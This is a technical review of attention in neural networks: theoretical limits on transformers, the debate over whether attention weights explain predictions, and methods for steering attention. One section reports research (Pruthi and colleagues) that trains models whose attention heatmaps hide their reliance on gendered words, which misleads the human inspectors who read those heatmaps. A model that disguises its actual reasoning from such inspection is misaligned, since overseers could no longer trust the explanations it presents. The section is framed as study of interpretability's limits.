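Changing one symbol alters the vector at its own position by an amount that does not shrink with n. In the first layer, every other position receives that change multiplied by an attention weight of order 1/n. In the second layer, each of these positions again receives a change of order 1/n from the altered position. It also receives a weighted average of the changes at the remaining positions, which is of order 1/n because each of those changes is of order 1/n and the weights sum to one. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, and since the number of layers does not grow with n, the final change at every position other than the altered one is still of order 1/n.

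Hahn's printed inequality for this step includes the changes in the vectors but omits the change in the attention weights. The result still holds because, when one position's score changes, softmax moves weight roughly in proportion to the weight that position already has, which is of order 1/n. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* includes this redistribution term in its proof of a similar bound for models that read from left to right, and the term there is also of order 1/n.

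If the output layer has Lipschitz constant L, and the final vectors for two strings that differ in one bit are at most K/n apart, then their predicted probabilities differ by at most LK/n. Giving even strings a probability of at least 0.9 and odd strings at most 0.1 requires a difference of at least 0.8, which is impossible once n exceeds 1.25 · L · K. Hahn applied the idea to next-symbol prediction, with strings that can end only after an even number of ones. As the strings get longer, the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly its probabilities fit the data, approaches that of a model based only on how often each symbol occurs. For matching two types of brackets, the cross-entropy likewise stays above the best possible value by at least a fixed amount.

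Hahn notes that the result is asymptotic, and that for any maximum length, some transformer performs perfectly on inputs up to that length. The result may not matter at ordinary lengths because of the constant exp(2A). The table shows the most weight that one position can hold under Hahn's assumption.

| Input length n | Scores between −1 and 1 | Scores between −5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.996 |
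| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000007 | 0.02 |

When attention scores range from −5 to 5, a head reading 10,000 tokens can still put most of its weight on one token. Hahn's lemma therefore gives no reason to expect that changing one word in an ordinary prompt will have little effect.

### How a transformer can escape the limit

The lemma limits a transformer's confidence but not its accuracy. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a hand-built two-layer transformer that solves parity at every length. Its first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the fraction of ones in the string. A feed-forward layer uses this fraction to mark position k, where k is the number of ones. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between their outputs shows whether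 k is odd or even.

For an even number of positions n, the resulting logit is

s = ± 2 · tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign when k is odd, a minus sign when k is even, and c a positive constant set by the designer. The sign is always right, so a model that accepts a string when the probability is above one half makes no mistakes. But with n = 100 and c = 1, the probability is only 0.50004 for odd strings and 0.49996 for even ones. The margin shrinks along with the influence of each bit.

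Chiang and Cholak then used layer normalisation to make the model's predictions confident. They added a layer that sets every entry of the final vector to zero except two, which hold s and −s. If ε is zero, normalisation rescales this vector to a fixed size however small s is, and the output layer can turn it into a probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. This breaks Hahn's assumption, because normalisation without ε has no Lipschitz constant. It can move two vectors on opposite sides of zero far apart, however close together they were.

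Practical models use a positive ε, so the lemma applies again. With ε = 10⁻⁵, normalisation can multiply s by at most 316. The logit of 0.00015 from the example becomes about 0.05, a probability of 0.51. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the version with a positive ε had a lower cross-entropy than the one without normalisation, but its cross-entropy still approached chance level as the strings got longer.

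They also found a way around the assumption of bounded attention scores. In the easier task of reporting the first bit of a string, a head with a fixed score advantage for the first position puts less weight on it as the string gets longer. If the model multiplies all its attention scores by log n, where n is the string's length, the advantage grows with the length, and the first position can keep at least half the weight. This change allowed models trained only on short strings to handle strings of length 1,000. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, it raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences had more. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

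Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to solve parity, although they tried many settings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation. They measure a task by its average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. The average sensitivity is n for parity, 1 for reporting the first bit, and about √n for reporting the majority bit.

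Their first theorem describes a trade-off. A quantity that grows with the size of the model's weights, multiplied by the average squared amplification from normalisation, must be at least about

average sensitivity / √(n log n)

For parity, this grows without limit as n increases. The model's weights must therefore keep growing, or normalisation must amplify its input vectors more and more, which happens when those vectors have almost no variance. For the first bit and the majority bit, the theorem requires no such growth on average.

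The second theorem shows that a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity drastically changes its predictions on sufficiently long inputs. This happens because the amplification depends on very small numbers, which the random change disturbs. Gradient descent would have to find a point surrounded by weight settings that do not work. Chiang and Cholak had seen this in their construction, where a slight change to a single weight made the loss swing up and down.

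Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect rose steadily with string length. For the less sensitive tasks, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. When the model could write down the parity of each prefix, so that each step depended only on one new bit and the previous answer, the effect stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

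These results suggest that training seldom produces a transformer that relies on extreme amplification, so a moderate output constant is more plausible for trained models than the worst case implies. They don't establish that the constant is moderate, because the theorems concern very long inputs and models without a causal mask, and they describe the set of possible weights rather than how training changes them.

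### A certificate for one trained model

The constants can be computed for a particular model and prompt. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) computed them in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* to prove that part of a prompt cannot affect the answer. Their prompts consist of a fixed string, free tokens and a fixed final token. A model is "overwhelmed" by the fixed string if changing the free tokens cannot change its top next token.

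Their algorithm first finds the lowest and highest attention scores that each position could receive from the final token. It uses these to calculate the most weight that the free tokens could take and how much the total weight on the fixed tokens could vary. Multiplying these amounts by the size of the vectors involved gives a limit on the change in the attention output, much like the norm bound. Multiplying that limit by the Lipschitz constant of the output matrix gives a limit on the change in any logit. The algorithm then runs the model on one example and checks whether the logit limit is below half the margin. If it is, the top token is provably the same for every permitted choice of free tokens. If not, the algorithm returns "inconclusive".

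Stambler and colleagues ran a narrower version on a one-layer transformer they had trained on news articles. The free tokens had to be a reordering of either some lines from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. The fixed strings were random tokens, news sentences or the words "what is it" repeated, up to 500 tokens in all. For some of these prompts, including ones that combined the *Hamlet* passage with the repeated words, the algorithm certified that no reordering of the passage can change the model's next token.

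The limit on the logits generally fell as the fixed string grew, with sharp drops at about 180 and 350 tokens. A longer fixed string leaves less attention weight for the free tokens, so a reordering can redistribute less weight.

A certificate covers one token at a time. Stambler and colleagues let the model continue writing and added each new token to the fixed part. The guarantee held throughout for the *Hamlet* passage with repeated or random fixed strings, but it stopped holding after a few tokens with news sentences or the longer passage.

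Two features of the set-up made the proof easier. First, the model has no normalisation between attention and the output matrix, so the factor 1/S does not appear. Second, it normalises the token vectors before attention using the mean and variance of each entry over all positions in the prompt. Reordering the tokens leaves these unchanged, so only attention can depend on the order. Most transformers normalise each position separately and normalise again just before the output matrix.

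The same method extends to deeper models by multiplying in each layer's Lipschitz constant, but Stambler and colleagues report that the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful.

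## Evidence from recurrent classifiers with one attention layer

Most of the early experiments on attention redistribution came out of a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next. These had a single attention layer between the recurrent part and the output layer. Dangal and Shakya note that the studies also dealt largely with classification rather than text generation.

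The typical model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state hₜ for each word t. One set of attention weights averages the hidden states, which therefore play the role of value vectors. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review is positive, the output layer needs only one readout vector θ and a constant b. Since the weights sum to one,

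logit = b + θ · Σₜ aₜhₜ = Σₜ aₜzₜ, where zₜ = b + θ · hₜ

The word score zₜ is the logit the model would produce if all the attention went to word t. The actual logit is the attention-weighted average of the word scores, and no later layer can reduce or amplify a change in this average.

If R is the gap between the highest and lowest word scores, moving a share T of the weight changes the logit by at most T · R and the probability by at most T · R / 4. This gives the upper bound. The dispute was about the other two claims: that a large redistribution must change the output (the lower bound), and that larger weights or redistributions tend to go with larger output changes (the statistical claim).

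### Attention weights and other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, leave-one-out and the gradient. The gradient is how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between the weights and each measure.

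| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Posts about baseball or hockey (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, without recurrence, so each hidden state holds information about only one word. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at one word can hold information about any other word in the text. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is why the correlations are lower for the BiLSTM.

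These comparisons test the version of the statistical claim that uses the attention weights themselves, and for the BiLSTM they support it only weakly. Leave-one-out also does not isolate the effect of redistribution here, because removing a word makes the recurrent network compute new hidden states for all the other words.

Part of the weakness may come from the noise that unimportant words add to Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace answered that gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, although the same noise should affect both comparisons. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used the ordinary correlation coefficient, which depends mostly on the largest values, and reported much higher figures for a similar network. The correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and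 0.72 on the sports posts, though only 0.19 on detecting paraphrased questions. The two groups trained their own models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that attention identifies the few most important words better than it ranks the rest.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times, which tests the lower bound. For the negative review in which the heatmap highlighted "waste", the median change in the output was 0.006. Many other texts also showed small changes, including texts in which one word held most of the weight. Shuffling almost always moves that weight to another word, so these texts contradict the lower bound by combining a large redistribution with an output change close to zero.

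For each text, they then used an optimiser to search for weights as far as possible from the original ones, while keeping the output within a total variation distance of 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It often found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. For the review above, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Distant alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high.

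Diabetes was an exception. The task was to predict from a hospital record, about 1,900 words long on average, whether the patient had been diagnosed with diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternatives close to the original weights. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are reliable signs of diabetes, which the model has to attend to in order to make a positive prediction.

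### Why so many weightings agree

The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the classifier reduces 179 attention weights to one number. By the earlier counting argument, at least 177 independent directions of redistribution leave that number unchanged.

The counting argument makes the adversarial weights unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why most shuffles have little effect, since a random shuffle is unlikely to follow one of the directions that leave the output unchanged. Most shuffles can have little effect only if the word scores are similar, or if the probability is already so close to 0 or 1 that changes in the logit hardly affect it.

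Suppose every word score in a negative review lies between −6 and −4. The logit then lies in that range too, whatever the attention weights are, and the probability of "positive" stays between 0.002 and 0.018. If the original output is 0.01, every set of weights passes the test because the new output is always within 0.01 of the original. A BiLSTM could easily produce such scores, because its state at any word, even "was", can carry the sentiment of the whole review.

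The diabetes result needs a different pattern of scores. Suppose one word that names the disease has a score of 6 and every other word has a score of −4. A prediction of 0.95 then requires about 69% of the weight on that word, and staying within 0.01 of that prediction requires at least 67%, so no more than about a third of the weight can move. If a shuffle leaves the word with almost no weight, the probability falls to about 0.02. In a record without the word, every score is −4, so the weights don't affect the output.

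Mohankumar and colleagues tested whether similarity between hidden states explains why shuffling attention weights can have little effect on the output. They measured similarity as the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their tasks and was 0.69 on IMDB, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. They then trained networks with a penalty on this similarity, which lowered it to 0.08 on IMDB and reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output significantly in the penalised networks but had little effect in the ordinary ones on several datasets.

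This is good evidence that the response to redistribution depends on the hidden states, as the distance bound implies. Similarity alone may not explain the original results, because the states were far from identical (a cosine of 0.69 is an angle of about 46 degrees) and the penalty may have changed other things about the network. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes a related finding by Tutek and Šnajder that all input tokens in such models have roughly the same influence on the prediction.

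### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim than Jain and Wallace had. They asked only whether the attention weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the output, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest and reran the output layer. This redistributed attention without changing the hidden states.

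Their classifiers chose among five or ten labels. The main model attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document, and the test altered only the attention to sentences. The table shows how often deleting one sentence changed the chosen label.

| Dataset | Sentence with the most weight | Another sentence, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
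| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

In most texts, deleting the highest-weighted sentence also changed the probabilities more than deleting the random one. In most of the exceptions, the two sentences had nearly equal weights. This supports the statistical claim, but the size of the effect was much less predictable. Even when two weights differed by 0.4, deleting one sentence often had almost the same effect as deleting the other.

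Removing the sentence with the most attention left the predicted label unchanged in at least 85% of cases, although most of these documents had only a few sentences. Some of the changes in output may have been too small to overcome the model's margin between labels. Serrano and Smith also point to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

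They next deleted items one after another, starting with the largest attention weight, until the label changed. In models that attended directly to hundreds of words, they often had to delete a large fraction of the text. They compared this order with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the winning label's probability with respect to each weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

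The attention order usually needed fewer deletions than the random order but often needed more than the gradient order. The test covered 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder. In ten of them, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

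The word scores show why. For a yes-or-no classifier, the earlier deletion formula becomes

change in logit = p / (1 − p) · (logit − zₜ)

where p is the deleted weight. The gradient with respect to a weight reflects the word score, so it shows which items support the decision, and the weight alone does not.

The encoder also affected how many deletions it took to change the label. It took far fewer than with a recurrent encoder when each hidden state drew on only two neighbouring words on each side, and fewer still when the model had no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder. Recurrent networks apparently spread the evidence over many hidden states, so deleting a few leaves most of it in place.

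Researchers still test attention weights by deleting inputs. *CVTA* (2026), which proposes an attention model for irregular medical time series, deleted the three variables with the most attention and found that the squared prediction error rose by 0.0417. Deleting the three with the least attention changed it by about 0.00001. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful. But deleting the top three moves much more weight than deleting the bottom three, so the result shows that the two extremes differ but not that attention ranks the variables well.

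### Weights that a model could have produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their conclusions from shuffled and adversarial weights. They mainly argued that the network computes attention weights from its hidden states, using a component trained jointly with the rest of the network, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce their alternatives.

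Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. If a review contains several damning phrases, two heatmaps could highlight different phrases and both be reasonable explanations.

The first argument, like the similar objection by Bhardwaj and colleagues, does not apply when someone edits the weights by hand, so Jain and Wallace's counterexamples remain valid for that purpose. But a person reading a heatmap is more interested in patterns the model could produce, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

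Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with attention weights fixed at uniform values. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic. They dropped AG News and the sports posts from further tests because attention can't be expected to explain a model that doesn't need it.

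This baseline doesn't test any of the three claims about prediction, because the rest of the network can adapt to uniform weights during training. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that an IMDB model trained with uniform weights lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while a normally trained one lost 6.3 points when they made its weights uniform after training.

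Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The attention weights were similar across models on SST, a set of short film-review sentences. They differed widely on diabetes records with a negative label, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights far from the originals there. The comparison is only weak evidence about the lower bound, because each model has its own hidden states as well as its own attention weights.

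Their strongest test was to train an adversary. This was a complete network, with one set of parameters for the whole dataset, that learned to minimise

(output distance from the original model) − λ · (attention distance from the original model)

Output distance is total variation distance and attention distance is KL divergence. A larger λ puts more pressure on the attention weights to differ. The table shows averages over the test texts.

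| Task | Pressure λ | Attention distance (Jensen-Shannon) | Output distance (total variation) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.41 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.051 | 0.690 |

When λ is 0, the adversary only imitates the original outputs, and its own outputs still differ from them by 0.011 or 0.012. Moving the attention most of the way to the maximum distance of 0.69 adds only 0.003 to that difference. So the lower bound fails even with attention weights that a network would compute, although the adversary tests a looser version of the bound because its hidden states also differ from the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but say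 that the original search made this look much easier than it is.

The diabetes exception is also hard to see in the averages, because about 80% of the test records are negative and their predictions are easy to preserve. At an attention distance of 0.65, the output changes by an average of only 0.05, but F1 on the positive records falls from 0.779 to 0.690.

Their last experiment asked whether learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple diagnostic network that processes each word on its own and then averages the results with weights supplied from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

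| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The diagnostic network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with those it learned for itself, so the BiLSTM's weights do identify words relevant to the task. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on anemia, where its attention had stayed closer to the original. On SST and IMDB they were even worse than uniform weights. Yet the adversary classified the same texts well, presumably because its hidden states at uninformative words carried information from the informative ones.

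The diagnostic network compares attention weights with the correct labels, so it does not test any of the three claims about output change. A word can be relevant to the label even if the BiLSTM's output does not depend on how much weight that word gets.

Much of the later argument was about what "explanation" means. Bibal and colleagues distinguish faithful explanations, which match how the model works, from plausible ones, which convince a person. Only faithfulness depends on how the output responds to the attention weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) argues that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

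### Models trained to hide their attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from words needed for the task. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gendered words such as "she" and "Mr." would help predict the occupation. A BiLSTM placed 50.3% of its attention on these words. Its accuracy was 96.4% with them and 93.3% without them.

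They then added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ · log(1 − attention on the gender words)

With λ at 0.1, attention on the gender words fell to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The pattern was similar when the task was to identify a person's gender from a biography, where the BiLSTM reached 100% accuracy with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. The penalty cut the pronouns' share of attention from 96.8% to less than a millionth of one percent, and accuracy remained at 100%.

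Pruthi and colleagues found that the models did this in two ways. The BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring hidden states before attention was applied. When the researchers set the remaining attention weight on the pronouns to zero, the model still identified over 99% of genders correctly. A simpler model without a recurrent part could not pass information along, so it made the vectors of the gender words much longer. It gave the pronouns between 0.8% and 3.4% of its attention, depending on λ. Removing that share cut its accuracy from over 99% to about 50%.

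The upper bound still holds for the simpler model, but it is weak, because the long vectors make the constant so large that moving a few percent of the attention weight can reverse a prediction. As noted earlier, an upper bound can fail when the input changes. In the BiLSTM, for example, replacing "Ms." with "Mr." can alter the hidden states at other words, and so the prediction, even if the word itself receives no attention before or after the change.

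Penalising attention to relevant text sometimes lowered accuracy. In one task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. The BiLSTM's attention to the review fell from 77.7% to 0.04%, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%. They suspect that the model was too small to reduce this attention and stay accurate, since BERT kept its accuracy of about 90% under a similar penalty.

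These experiments compare the overall accuracy of separately trained models, so they don't measure how a given redistribution changes the output for a given text. They do show that a low attention weight doesn't guarantee low influence. Three graduate students who looked at heatmaps from the occupation models thought that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the penalised model's.

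### Single texts, pairs of texts and translation

Most of the tasks so far involve assigning one of a few labels to a single text. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on a wider range of tasks. The scores below are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU.

| Task | Original score | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 96.4 | −0.9 |
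| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −54.8 |
| Questions about very short stories (bAbI) | 96.1 | −67.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −29.7 |

Shuffling the attention weights barely affects the classification of single texts, but it reduces SNLI accuracy to about chance for three labels and the translation score to almost zero. The output probabilities also change little for single texts, even when the top weight is above 0.75, and considerably more for the other tasks. The lower bound therefore fails as a general rule, but on some tasks a typical large redistribution does change the output a great deal, so the statistical claim must also specify the task.

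Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the query. In tasks with a single text, the query is a fixed learned vector, so each word's score depends only on its own hidden state. They argue that attention then acts as a gate that scales each hidden state, and that its weights do not reveal the model's reasoning. In tasks with two texts, the query comes from the second text, such as a question, and the weights depend on how the two texts relate.

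That can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling changes the positive predictions for diabetes, which is a single-text task. The content of the hidden states seems to matter more. When the task is to answer a question about a story, often only one or two positions indicate the answer and others indicate different answers, so moving the attention weight changes the output. In a film review, many positions indicate the same label, so moving the weight has less effect.

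Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in transformers, and scores fell substantially on single texts as well. In a transformer, every token has its own query, so the weights depend on pairs of tokens even within a single text.

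## Evidence from changing attention inside transformers

Vashishth and colleagues shuffled every attention weight at random, which destroys useful and useless patterns together. Later experiments on transformers have been more selective. A transformer has many heads in each of many layers, so an experimenter can change all the heads, a chosen few, or only the link from one position to another. The results range from no detectable effect to the model no longer answering.

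One rule describes most of these interventions. If a group of positions holds a total weight w, adding b to all their attention scores multiplies the group's odds by exp(b):

w′ / (1 − w′) = exp(b) · w / (1 − w)

The redistribution is w′ − w. The rule is exact for a given set of scores, but when an experimenter biases several layers, the later layers also compute new scores.

### The same bias in every head

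Dangal and Shakya started from the idea that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay context along a sentence, so extra attention to them should help the model. The researchers added a bias of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores in all heads and layers of four models, and reported results by distance, measured in tokens back.

| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect, in percentage points |
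|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | None significant (at best +0.33) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | None significant |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at distances 10–30, −0.3 at 40–90, about zero overall |

They also checked that the bias had moved attention. At distance 5, the average weight on function words rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-1B. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than driving it.

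The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The percentage points are changes in "degradation", which the paper defines only as a ratio of attention weights that measures how far the average attention to a token d positions back falls below the attention to a token five positions back. Dangal and Shakya call the results behavioural but do not say which output they measured. If the figures are attention ratios, the experiment does not test the output. If they do measure predictions, they average gains and losses, so an average near zero is compatible with large changes in both directions on individual texts.

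The size of the redistribution is also unclear. In OPT, the average weight per position rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. A bias of 2 should usually have a much larger effect, because it multiplies the odds of attending to function words by 7.4. For example, it would raise a head's weight on them from 30% to 76%. For the relative rise to be only 16% to 24%, function words must already have held about 80% of the weight, or the check must have averaged in other tokens. The second explanation seems more likely, since 0.0113 is also the paper's figure for OPT's average attention to any token five positions back. The check also covered only distance 5, while the absence of a benefit matters most at distances of 40 to 90, as Dangal and Shakya acknowledge.

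The harm in LLaMA-3B was greatest with a bias of 0.1, the weakest tested. In a head that gives function words 30% of its attention weight, this bias would move about 2% of the total weight. Because the effect peaks at the smallest redistribution, it looks more like noise from two seeds than a response to attention. The null result for LLaMA-1B is also weak evidence with only two seeds. All four models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters.

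Inserting new commas had a clearer effect. At distance 80 in GPT-2, extra commas between content words lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random content words inserted at random places. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, since a new comma adds new vectors while the bias only gives more weight to existing ones. This inference fits the formula for the head output, although their bias also changed later vectors, as noted earlier.

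A constant bias in every head can change the output a great deal when it favours other tokens. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* tests InstABoost on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. InstABoost adds the bias to the tokens of an instruction, which multiplies their odds by up to 20. The table gives the percentage of responses that did what the task required, with PASTA and SpotLight for comparison.

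| Type of task | Instruction only | InstABoost | SpotLight | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 88.0 | 92.7 | 82.3 |
| Adopting an AI persona | 86.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 88.5 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The gain on emotion tasks far exceeds the margin of error of 4 to 5 points, but the differences in the last two rows do not, so more attention to the instruction did not reliably help there. The emotion result shows that a uniform bias can be effective, despite Dangal and Shakya's null results, though InstABoost's test used a larger model trained to follow instructions.

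SpotLight's weakness shows why the size of the bias should depend on the head. It chooses a separate bias for each query, and the bias is largest where the instruction has the least weight. If an instruction holds 0.1% of a head's attention weight and the target is 30%, SpotLight multiplies the odds by about 300, which raises the weight to 23%. InstABoost with a factor of 10 raises it to 1%. SpotLight therefore overrides the attention of heads that barely used the instruction. At a target of 40%, the model responded to "How do you define art?" by expressing sadness, as instructed, but never answered the question.

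### Replacing attention with its average

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over many texts, so that the weights were the same for every input. A head might then always give most of its weight to the previous position, for example. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which all process a whole passage at once, and trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model.

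With every head fixed in this way, performance fell by 8% on average over six tasks. Fixing the half of the heads that depended least on the input usually made little difference and sometimes helped. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Original attention | Average attention | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
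| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The loss on CoLA was a third, larger than the average. The last column shows that the models still needed information from other positions, even where the choice of positions did not have to change with each text.

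Part of the reason is that many heads' attention weights hardly vary. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the patterns had most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text. For such a head, the average may be close to the weights it replaces, so little attention moves.

Hassid and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each altered model, which can compensate for changes in the vectors it receives. Their results therefore measure how much task information survives, and a model's own predictions could change more. The loss was larger when they tested the models on predicting hidden words, the models' original training task. The average log-probability of the right word was about −2 with normal attention and fell by 1 to 1.5 when attention was altered. They attribute this larger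 loss to the models' specialisation in that task. They also found that the models with the best original scores lost the most, so results from these older models may understate how much stronger models depend on attention.

### Steering chosen heads

PASTA was an early method for changing attention in selected heads only. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) multiplied the attention weights outside a marked span by 0.01, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. This increases the ratio of weight inside the span to weight outside it 100-fold, so a span with 5% of a head's weight ends up with 84%. To find useful heads, they applied this change to each head alone on samples from four tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task, typically 50 to 100 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B.

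The changes in output were large. When asked for a person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON for 60.0% of prompts without steering and 96.6% with it. In the CounterFact test, each prompt gives an old fact and a newer one that replaces it. Marking the new fact raised the share of cases in which the model preferred it from 58.5% to 99.6%.

But steering could improve the form of an answer and damage its content. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share with the correct occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. In LLaMA-7B, steering all the heads gave worse JSON results than no steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this amplified the marked text and weakened other information the model needed.

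These experiments show that some heads strongly influence the output. The researchers selected heads by how much steering them improved the results, so the experiments do not show what a typical head does. The setting also may not transfer. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) chose 50 heads using a few handmade examples and steered them with the recommended factor of 0.01. Performance fell on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as including exactly ten placeholders.

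More recent work chooses heads with less computation. Li and colleagues selected heads in which a token's key changed most when the question in the prompt became relevant to that token. Their method, SEKA, then strengthens the part of each marked key that lies along learned directions associated with relevance. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion. They also tried random directions to separate the effect of the learned directions from that of the choice of heads. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B on CounterFact and on a task that asks the model to change every "he" and "she" to "they".

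| Steering | Prefers the new fact | Changes all pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 90.5 |
| Learned directions, chosen heads | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| Random directions, chosen heads | 95.0 | 88.7 |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.1 | 37.0 |

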